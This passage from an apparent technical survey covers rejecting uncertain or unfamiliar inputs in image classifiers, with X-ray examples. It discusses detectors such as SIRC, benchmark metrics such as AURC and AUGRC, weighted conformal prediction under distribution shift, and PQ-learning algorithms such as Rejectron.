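Fang and colleagues show that learning to detect inputs from unseen classes can be impossible even when no image could belong to both a known and an unseen class, because the training data don't reveal where the unseen classes lie. It becomes possible under restrictions, such as when the unseen classes differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look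 at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turned several of the negative results into positive ones by weakening the requirement so that the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case.

A detector fitted only to training data can work if some assumption about inputs from absent classes holds, such as that they lie far from the training examples. Li and colleagues showed that a network's features can fail to separate dogs from cats, and they argue that training on sample inputs from outside the known classes doesn't remove the underlying problem. They also find fundamental limitations in detectors that model the density of the inputs directly.

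### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, to reject more outsiders without losing softmax confidence's ability to rank known-class predictions. It combines softmax confidence s with a secondary score t that tends to be lower for outsiders:

score = −(1 − s) · (1 + exp(−b(t − a)))

SIRC sets a to three standard deviations below the mean of t on ordinary data, and b to one divided by that standard deviation, so it needs no outside data. For an ordinary input, the second factor is close to 1 and the ranking is almost the same as under softmax confidence, but the factor grows quickly as t falls.

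If an X-ray has a softmax confidence s of 0.97, then 1 − s is 0.03. When t is at its mean, the factor is 1.05 and the product is 0.03. When t is three standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 2 and the product is 0.06. At five standard deviations below, the factor is 8.4 and the product is 0.25, the same as for an X-ray with t at its mean and a confidence of 0.76.

In the ResNet-50 test, SIRC with the residual as its secondary score accepted 35.0% of inputs from unseen classes, compared with 43.3% for softmax confidence alone. Both accepted 52.1% of the errors on known classes. Replacing softmax confidence with entropy lowered the share of unseen-class inputs accepted to 30.1% but raised the share of known-class errors accepted to 54.0%. Results were similar for two other network architectures.

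SIRC also did little harm when the secondary score was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual was worse than chance at identifying outsiders, SIRC with entropy accepted 18.1% of the frames, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, accepted 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. Because different secondary scores help with different outsiders, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) later added SIRC+, which uses several at once.

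SIRC multiplies its two parts, whereas the optimal rule adds them, as both Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc, Paplham and Prusa point out. The difference matters most for very confident predictions. If an input from an absent class has a softmax confidence of 0.9999, a factor of 8.4 increases the product only from 0.0001 to 0.0008, and the input stays near the top of the ranking. If the parts were added, a high density ratio would be enough to reject it.

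However, some of SIRC's disadvantage comes from its settings. Franc, Paplham and Prusa gave SIRC and the additive rule a density ratio learned from pure samples of outsiders. On the measure they used for POSCOD, SIRC averaged 9.9 with its usual a and b, and the additive rule averaged 6.1. When they tuned both methods on the test data, which a hospital could not do, the averages fell to 6.3 for SIRC and 5.3 for the additive rule. With secondary scores from existing detectors, SIRC sometimes beat the additive rule, which is optimal only when its inputs are close to r and g. Ordinary detector scores may not be.

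### One score or two thresholds

Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, looked for a single measure that captures both confusion between classes and lack of knowledge about the input. Liang and colleagues also use a single score in generalized selective classification, with one threshold to try to reject ordinary errors, errors under covariate shift and inputs from new classes.

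Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, prefer two thresholds, accepting an input only if one score marks it as familiar and another marks its label as trustworthy. They compare systems using DS-F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of known-class inputs answered correctly. DS-F1 is calculated at the pair of thresholds that gives the best balance.

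Joint evaluation can change which classifier looks best. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network ordinarily and another with CutMix, which mixes patches from different training images. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as outside its training classes but worse at ranking its predictions on CIFAR-100. The ordinary network did better on the joint measures.

Adding a separate outsider score to softmax confidence gave clear gains when the outsiders were very different from the training images, but only marginal gains when they were similar. Even the clear gains may be overstated, because DS-F1 uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. The two-threshold LVQ rule had the same advantage in the 2014 comparison. Two thresholds also cannot reproduce the optimal sum exactly. In the worked example, lowering the limit on r to 0.10 would reject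 the X-ray that is slightly doubtful in both respects, but it would also reject an X-ray with an r of 0.15 and a g of 0, which the system should answer.

A hospital with no examples from classes absent from training has to choose a detector without testing it on such cases. *Optimal Zero-Shot Regret Minimization for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Dadalto Câmara Gomes and Romanelli, combines existing detectors so that the hospital doesn't have to pick one. The method limits the worst-case regret, where regret is the loss from not having made the best choice in hindsight. It performed comparably to the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The system may still accept a new disease if none of the detectors can distinguish it from the classes in the training data.

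## Independent benchmarks of the rules

Much of the evidence for the logit margin, the Δ scores and CANARY comes from the researchers who proposed them. They chose the classifiers, the shifts and the settings of the rival scores, and any of these choices can change which score performs best. Researchers who were not proposing a score of their own have usually reported smaller differences between scores. In their tests, softmax confidence is hard to beat on ordinary data, and no score does well under every shift.

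### The earlier record

In 2022, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers were testing certainty scores in inconsistent ways, which made the results hard to compare. They built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares many scores on both ordinary errors and errors caused by shifts. Softmax confidence performed best overall, which they took as a sign of serious shortcomings in how the newer scores had been evaluated.

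*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, the Trust Score and ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. None of the advanced scores consistently outperformed softmax confidence. Only softmax confidence and DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared class probabilities, needed no special training, extra fitting or additional computation per image.

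Bernhardt and colleagues tested almost entirely on data without distribution shift, though one of their six datasets took its training and test images from different clinical centres. They concluded that a score that detects unfamiliar inputs well, or improves calibration, does not necessarily find errors well on familiar inputs.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied a much wider range of models, with 523 ImageNet classifiers. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, cite that study and FD-Shifts as evidence that elaborate scores rarely outperform those computed from a single pass through the network.

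A newer benchmark of eight medical image collections adds realistic shifts by including test images from elsewhere, such as abdominal CT scans from another data set and skin images from an outside centre. Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026) published its code as *FailCatcher*, which includes ten scores, among them softmax confidence, the top logit, dropout, ensembles and two nearest-neighbour distances. According to Kalita and Singh, no single score performed best across the benchmark's settings.

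### Clouds, noise and blur in satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how softmax confidence changes as a shift becomes more severe. They took 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a feature vector. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. For each encoder, they trained only a linear last layer, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

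Rejecting the least certain 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew. It fell slightly below zero for the random baseline under cloud and for three of the satellite encoders under noise. In those cases, the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, because rejecting 10% of predictions can raise accuracy by at most a ninth of its original value, even if every rejected prediction is wrong. The table shows this limit for cloud, along with the measured excess AURC. The limit and the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the mean accuracy.

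| Cloud | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

At severity 5, even a perfect score would have gained less than two points, so a gain near zero is weak evidence about the quality of the ordering. The last two columns are more informative. Excess AURC barely changed between severities 3 and 5, but as a share of the random ordering's excess it rose from about 0.26 on clear images to 0.51 at severity 3 and 0.71 at severity 5, so confidence lost most of its ability to rank predictions. Lehmann and colleagues describe a related problem under sensor noise, where excess AURC improved beyond severity 2 only because accuracy was approaching chance, which left little for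 any ordering to achieve.

They also counted confident errors on the images whose features had moved furthest. On average, for 9.9% of the test images, the corruption moved the feature vector further than the median distance and the classifier gave a wrong label with softmax confidence above 0.9. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept all of these errors. Half of the images lie above the median, so about one in five of that half got a confident wrong label. The share of all test images was 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for those trained on ordinary photographs.

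None of the three remedies tested consistently narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images left the average gap almost unchanged under moderate cloud (0.400 before and 0.403 after, for the satellite encoders). Averaging five last layers helped somewhat under moderate cloud but made matters worse for one encoder under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

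The experiment tested rejection only by softmax confidence, so it can't show whether a margin or a distance would have worked better. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing rejection on the feature vectors. Their measurements cast some doubt on this, because the arrangement of the feature vectors changed least in the satellite encoders, which were also the most overconfident. However, their measure of arrangement ignores any movement shared by all the images, which a distance to the training data could still detect.

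### Does the label survive a small change?

Another certainty score is based on how little a prediction changes when the image is altered slightly, since a prediction that changes with a little extra brightness looks fragile. Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each test image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that leave the label the same, and one minus the average change in confidence. If an X-ray keeps its label under five of the six changes and its confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (5/6 + 0.94)/2 = 0.89.

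The table compares the score with softmax confidence and the logit margin by their AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The test images were small photographs, pictures of scenes and retinal scans. In a "frozen" network, only the last layer was trained on the task.

| Classifiers | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frozen convolutional networks, four data sets | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
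| 3 frozen vision transformers, four data sets | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| 13 frozen networks of various designs, CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

Consistency came last in every row and made the classifier 8 to 15 times slower. Among predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, where a new signal would be most valuable, the share of unchanged labels had an AUROC of 0.508, which is no better than guessing.

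The explanation is a simple inequality. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. The label can flip only if

logit margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

If the top two logits are 6 and 4, the margin is 2, and no change with a length below 2/√2 = 1.41 can flip the label. Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin, which is already known, and on how far the logits move. The six changes can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions tend to move differently from those of correct predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the movement had an AUROC of 0.515, so it was almost useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

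Extra passes through the network can still improve the confidence score if the system averages their predictions. With the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single pass. With the 13 frozen networks, the two methods had equal AUROCs.

Among the shifted images, only noisy ones changed the result. On a standard set of 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, consistency was slightly worse than softmax confidence overall (0.828 against 0.835), but it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 under the four kinds of noise. Noise made the networks badly overconfident, with an average confidence 0.38 above their accuracy. The light blur was the most useful single change, and on its own it reached 0.878 under noise, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label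 that changes after blurring probably came from the noise.

A hospital could not count on this gain without labelled examples of the noise it will face. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and measured how much AUROC under noise improved over confidence alone:

| Data used to learn the combination | Gain under noise |
|---|---|
| Labelled images with the same corruption | 0.13 |
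| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Ordinary images only | 0.009 |
| Blur, weather and digital corruptions | 0.002 |

With blur held out instead of noise, the combination lowered AUROC by 0.046. The error predictor that Kamath and colleagues trained for question answering had a similar limitation, since its out-of-domain training examples helped most when they resembled the test data.

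The retinal scans show that a wrong label can be stable. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, but a quarter of the test scans did. A frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong labels for the rest survived the six changes as often as other labels did. Correcting the outputs for the true class frequencies raised the share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the networks trained on this task. When class frequencies shift, the correction by Saerens and colleagues is therefore the right response, and testing whether labels are stable doesn't help.

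Consistency also helped against images altered to fool the classifier. Such attacks raise confidence in the wrong class, so softmax confidence ranked attacked images above ordinary ones. At a medium attack strength, its AUROC was 0.105, compared with 0.80 for consistency. On four of the networks, an attacker who also tried to keep the wrong label stable reduced consistency's AUROC to 0.09, although only 6% of those attacks changed the label.

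### Why the studies disagree

The benchmarks disagree partly because they use different classifiers. The consistency score trailed softmax confidence by 0.057 with the frozen convolutional networks and by 0.016 with networks trained fully on the task. On pictures of scenes, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.686, against 0.892 for softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh attribute the energy score's weakness to the arbitrary scale of the logits in their frozen networks. Label smoothing can also change which score ranks first, because it makes softmax confidence perform worse.

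The ranking of the classifiers themselves can also change. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) reports that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 switched ranks at detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, when the X-rays came from a different source. DenseNet relied mainly on the upper right lung, both in confident correct predictions and in confident false positives. In the satellite study, the encoders' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical order). Their accuracy ranking was more stable, with a correlation of 0.39.

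Averaging over several shifts hides large differences between them. At severity 3, the satellite classifiers were 66% accurate under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. A benchmark with mostly mild blur tests different abilities from one with mostly noise, even if the data in both is called "corrupted".

A score's AUROC depends on the proportion of shifted inputs as well as on the shift itself. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean X-rays and 45% of grainy ones, and a confidence score gives every clean image one value and every grainy image a lower one. With the same classifier and score, the AUROC is 0.50 if every test image is grainy, because all the images get the same score. It is 0.80 if half are grainy, because most errors are in the low-scoring group, and 0.67 if 5% are grainy.

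Published benchmarks differ in whether they mix ordinary and shifted images. Liang and colleagues tested the margins on such a mixture, and Heng and Soh did the same with their Δ scores. In the satellite study, all the test images had the same kind of corruption at the same severity. A distance score that mainly detects corruption can look useful on a mixture and useless on the corrupted images alone. Both results are valid, but they apply to different situations. A hospital that adds a single portable scanner has a mixture of ordinary and shifted images, while one that replaces all its scanners at once has only shifted images.

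Distance scores also require more choices than softmax confidence, and studies make them differently. Liang and colleagues fitted their nearest-neighbour score to about five images per class, while Heng and Soh used the whole training set. Gogulapati measured the distance to class averages computed from 931 correctly labelled images. A poor result for one of these versions may therefore not apply to distance scores in general. Consistency scores are also sensitive to such choices. When Kalita and Singh made their six changes stronger, the AUROC on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

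### How AURC weights errors

Two studies can also disagree about the same predictions because they use different measures. AURC averages the selective risk over all coverages. An error at rank k affects the risk at coverage k/N and at every higher coverage, so with N predictions it adds

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

to the total. With ten predictions, an error at the top adds 0.293 and one at the bottom adds 0.010, a ratio of 29 to 1. With 10,000 predictions, the most certain error counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. A single mislabelled test image near the top can therefore noticeably worsen a score's AURC.

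Traub and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It replaces selective risk with the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones. If a system accepts one prediction out of ten and that prediction is wrong, selective risk is 100%, but generalized risk is 10%. Under AUGRC, an error at rank k adds (N − k + 1)/N², so its weight falls in equal steps down the ranking. With ten predictions, the weights run from 0.10 to 0.01.

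Suppose two scores rank the same ten predictions, three of which are wrong:

| Ordering | Ranks of the errors | AURC | AUGRC | Selective risk at 30% coverage | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.324 | 0.130 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Score B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.259 | 0.180 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Random, on average | any | 0.300 | 0.165 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

Lower is better in every column. Score B is better than a random ordering and score A is worse according to AURC, but AUGRC reverses both results. Score A identifies two of the three errors but badly misranks the third, and that one mistake raises its AURC more than the two successes lower it.

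B, which has the better AURC, is the right choice for a hospital that wants to automate only its easiest 30% of X-rays, while A, which has the better AUGRC, is better for one that wants to automate 80%. AUGRC summarizes performance across the whole range of thresholds more fairly, but a hospital that knows roughly what coverage it needs should compare the selective risks at that coverage instead of using either area.

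AUGRC also clarifies an argument about accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage curves because these mix the quality of the score with that of the classifier. An ensemble, for example, usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its curve is lower even if it ranks its errors no better. They reported AUROC instead. On a large test set, with accuracy a, the two measures are connected by

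AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For a fixed classifier, a higher AUROC always means a lower AUGRC, so both metrics rank confidence scores the same way. They can rank systems with different classifiers differently. A system with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.011, and one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. The second system's score separates errors from correct predictions better, but the first system accepts fewer errors on average because it makes fewer. AUROC is suitable for choosing a score for a classifier the hospital already owns, and AUGRC for choosing between complete systems.

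### Thresholds fixed beforehand

AURC, AUGRC and AUROC all compare test predictions with one another, so none of them uses a threshold chosen in advance. The same is true of accuracy after rejecting the least certain 10%, which on cloudy images means the least certain 10% of those cloudy images. A real system would keep the threshold chosen on clear images, and might then reject half of the cloudy ones or hardly any.

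Kalita and Singh fixed the threshold beforehand in two of their tests. In one, they used some corruptions to choose the threshold for a shift alarm, then tested the alarm on other corruptions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on shifted data and on unshifted data, was 0.94 with softmax confidence, 0.91 with the logit margin and 0.72 with consistency.

In the other test, they used unlabelled ordinary images to find a margin above which the six small changes should almost never flip a label. They applied the same cut-off to corrupted CIFAR-10 images. None of the accepted labels flipped, but the share of images above the cut-off fell from between 0.1% and 3.3% on ordinary images to between 0.02% and 0.8% on corrupted ones. The rule met its target by accepting almost no images, which a risk-coverage curve drawn on the corrupted images would not have shown.

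Gogulapati took candidate thresholds from one set of images, certified them on a second and measured the results once on a third, reporting the target, the certified bound and the observed error rate separately. All three sets contained ordinary images. Applying the same procedure to shifted test images would only require recording the coverage and error rate that the old threshold produces on each shift. This is worth doing because, in tests by Saeed and colleagues, two scores with almost equal AURC differed widely in how often they exceeded the target error rate.

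## Guarantees when the deployment data are different

The binomial certificates for a fixed threshold no longer apply when the deployment data change. Some guarantees still hold when the inputs change, but they require extra information. Weighted calibration requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become. PQ learning allows the inputs to change in any way, but it requires unlabelled deployment inputs and a known, limited family of classifiers. Both assume that the right label for each input stays the same, so neither guarantee would hold if a hospital adopted a new diagnostic guideline that changed the right label for some inputs.

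### Weighting the calibration data

A hospital that knows how its mix of X-rays has changed can reuse its old calibration set by giving each X-ray a weight equal to the density ratio:

w(x) = density of x in deployment / density of x in calibration

In the earlier example of a clinic that sent harder patients, easy X-rays fell from 50% to 10% of those accepted and hard ones rose from 50% to 90%. Their weights are therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the calibration set has 100 accepted X-rays of each kind, with 5 wrong labels on the easy ones and 20 on the hard ones, the weighted error rate is

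(5 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.8) / (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.8) = 37/200 = 18.5%

The hospital can repeat this calculation for other thresholds and choose one that meets its target, without any new labels.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applied the same weights to conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. Each calibration example gets a score that is higher the less plausible the classifier rates its true label, such as one minus the probability of that label. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than a threshold. With n calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the calibration score at rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. If the old and new data come from the same distribution, the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%. Papers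 on the method call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of inputs answered.

The weighted version adds up the weights of the calibration scores, starting from the lowest score, and sets the threshold where the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score is treated as infinite. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the threshold rises when difficult inputs become more common and falls when easy ones do.

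A small example with a target of 70% shows how weighting can lead to a rejection. Six calibration X-rays from a fixed scanner have scores between 0.05 and 0.30, and three from a portable scanner have scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The unweighted threshold is the seventh score, 0.40. If portable images go from a third of the X-rays to two thirds, each gets a weight of 2 and each fixed-scanner image gets 0.5. For a new portable image, the total weight is 3 + 6 + 2 = 11. Adding the weights in order of score reaches 70% of this total only at 0.70, which becomes the new threshold. The minimum probability for a label to enter the set therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If the new image has probabilities of 0.65 for pneumonia and 0.35 for no pneumonia, the old threshold returns only "pneumonia" and the new one returns both labels. A system that answers only when the set has one label would now reject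 the image.

When a system answers only if its prediction set contains a single label, the guarantee still applies to all inputs together, so the error rate among its answers can be higher. For example, if 10% of the sets miss the true label and half of the sets contain a single label, as many as 20% of the answers could be wrong.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They predicted a number rather than a class, so their prediction sets were intervals. They simulated a shift by resampling the test data with known weights. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% of the time with it. Weighting raised the figure under the shift to 90.8%, but the results varied more across random splits of the data.

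### The loss of effective sample size

The results vary more because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the calculation. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration X-rays come from portable scanners, as do half of the deployment X-rays. Portable images get a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and the others get 0.5/0.95 = 0.53, which gives an effective sample size of 190. With only 10 portable images in the calibration set, it would be 40. With none, the density ratio is infinite for half of the deployment X-rays, and the method fails because no weighting of fixed-scanner images can estimate how often the classifier is wrong on portable ones.

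The guarantee by Tibshirani and colleagues also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a bad threshold. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares ways to make the guarantee hold for most calibration sets. One is rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the first scanner example, this keeps all 50 portable images and about 50 of the others. These 100 images are a fair sample of the deployment data, so the usual binomial bound applies to them. If the system answers all 100 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is 3.0%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 correct answers without a shift.

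Bounds based on the largest weight can be far too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, the density ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. These bounds treat the calibration set as about 21 times smaller, but by the formula above, the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

### Estimating the weights

In practice the hospital has to estimate the density ratio, for example by training a second classifier to tell deployment X-rays from calibration ones. The guarantee is then no longer exact, and the estimate is least reliable where calibration data are scarce, which is also where the weights matter most.

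*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead chooses weights, up to a set maximum, that make the calibration inputs resemble the deployment inputs as closely as possible. Its bound on the error in the guarantee has one main term for the remaining mismatch and another proportional to 1/√(effective sample size). A low maximum weight keeps the second term small but can leave a large mismatch.

If some deployment inputs resemble nothing in the calibration set, no choice of weights can make both terms small. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore also let the method drop deployment inputs, provided it keeps a chosen minimum share, and then recompute the weights for the rest. The guarantee applies only to the inputs it keeps, so dropping the others is a form of novelty rejection. On tests of molecular property prediction, their approach reduced the gap between the promised and actual rates by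 more than half compared with existing methods.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first general guarantees for arbitrary changes in the inputs. They call the setting PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a classifier together with a rule for rejecting inputs. With high probability, two rates must add up to no more than a small number ε:

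- the share of inputs from Q that the classifier answers wrongly
- the share of inputs from P that it rejects

The first rate is the generalized risk used in AUGRC, not selective risk.

The second rate refers to P because no method can guarantee few rejections on Q. If every deployment X-ray is unlike the training data, the system should reject them all. But the share rejected from Q can exceed the share rejected from P by at most the total variation distance, the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if 30% of deployment X-rays come from a new scanner and the rest come from P, a system that rejects 1% of X-rays from P rejects at most 31% in deployment.

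Abstention is necessary because the training labels may not determine the labels of different inputs, as in the extreme case where every training example is the same X-ray. Unlabelled deployment inputs are necessary because almost every classifier makes some errors, and if the reject rule is fixed before any deployment data arrive, an attacker can find one input that is accepted and misclassified and submit it repeatedly. The same error can also recur without an attacker, for example when many patients have the same new disease.

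### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true labelling belongs to a known class of rules and that the training labels contain no mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Find a rule h in the class that gives every training example the right label.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most deployment inputs not yet rejected.
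3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

Suppose each patient has a single measurement, and the disease is present exactly when the measurement lies in some unknown interval. The training set has healthy patients at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 and patients with the disease at 5 and 6. The classifier h predicts disease for measurements from 5 to 6. The true interval must include 5 and 6, but it could begin anywhere above 3 and end anywhere below 8. If the deployment inputs include 3.4 and 7.5, but none between 3 and 3.4 or between 7.5 and 8, the interval from 3.4 to 7.5 agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees with it on as many deployment inputs as possible. Rejectron rejects the inputs where the two intervals disagree, which are those from 3.4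 to just below 5 and from just above 6 to 7.5. It makes no errors on the deployment inputs it accepts.

The unlabelled inputs matter more when no training patient has the disease. Suppose there are 100 healthy training patients with different measurements, and h answers "healthy" everywhere. The disease interval could lie in any of the 101 gaps between or beyond their measurements, and rejecting every gap would reject almost every new patient. Suppose also that 12 of 100 deployment patients fall in the gap between 4.31 and 4.38, and no other gap has more than two. With ε at 5%, Rejectron finds an interval inside the crowded gap that disagrees with h on 12% of the deployment patients, and rejects it. The best remaining interval disagrees on only 2%, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops. On the accepted patients, h makes no errors if the disease interval is in the crowded gap, and at most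 two if it is anywhere else.

The true labelling is one of the rules that agree with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs not yet rejected, the true labelling would disagree with h on all of those errors, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, and a sufficiently simple reject rule that rejects no training examples will rarely reject new inputs from the same source. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

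### The bound and its price

The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from P and is wrong on at most 2ε* of those from Q, where

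ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For intervals with n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ε* is 13%, so the guarantee limits errors to at most 26% of deployment inputs. With a million examples of each kind, ε* is 1.5% and the error limit is 3.1%. The actual rates may be much lower, since the bound covers the worst possible pair of distributions.

Without a shift, the error falls in proportion to d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of examples halves it. Under PQ learning, it falls only in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better for some classes. The guarantees also weaken more than usual when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 2% of the training and deployment data, no method can guarantee that both the errors and the rejections stay below 5%.

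Their experiment used a simpler method on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier to recognise eight lower-case letters and another to distinguish training images from deployment images, then rejected images that looked like deployment data. One deployment set mixed ordinary letters with capitals, and the other mixed them with thousands of nearly identical copies of a few misclassified letters. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters on both sets. SelectiveNet rejected many of the capitals, but only 24% of the set with the copied errors, compared with 21% of ordinary letters. Its reject rule was fixed without using the deployment images, so the repetition could not affect it.

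### Easier computation and a better bound

A classifier that distinguishes training data from deployment data does not always find the inputs to reject. Kalai and Kanade (2021) give an example in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, using straight-line boundaries through the origin. The training data are a point u and its mirror image −u, and the deployment data also include v and −v in another direction. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the system should reject the second pair. But any line through the origin puts u and −u on opposite sides, so no such line separates the first pair from the second.

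Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by predicted label. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate them. Within each slice, the algorithm looks for rules that pick out deployment inputs while almost never picking out training inputs. This task is called reliable learning, and Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is equivalent to it, so an efficient method for either gives one for the other. They also give evidence that both tasks are harder than learning from clean labels but easier than learning from arbitrarily noisy labels, which Rejectron's search requires. Both tasks remain hard for some very simple rules. An efficient method for PQ learning with rules of the form "feature 1 and feature 4 are both present" would have solved a longstanding open problem in learning theory at the time.

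In a second paper, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, returned to Chow's setting, in which each rejection costs c. Their method considers every rule that fits the training labels, and chooses the rejections that minimise the total loss under the worst of these rules. The expected loss per deployment input is at most

c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

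With c = 0.2, a distance of 0.1, intervals and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.02 + 0.006 = 0.026. The second term is much smaller than the PQ bound because the method minimises the combined loss on the deployment data without having to limit rejections on P separately. The first term is roughly the loss the hospital would incur if it knew which 10% of its inputs were unfamiliar and rejected exactly those. The bound holds only on average, and one that holds with high probability must include an extra loss proportional to c/√n.

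### Refusing a whole data set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a cruder kind of abstention, in which the learner accepts or refuses a whole deployment set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the deployment distribution. If there has been no shift, the learner must accept with high probability.

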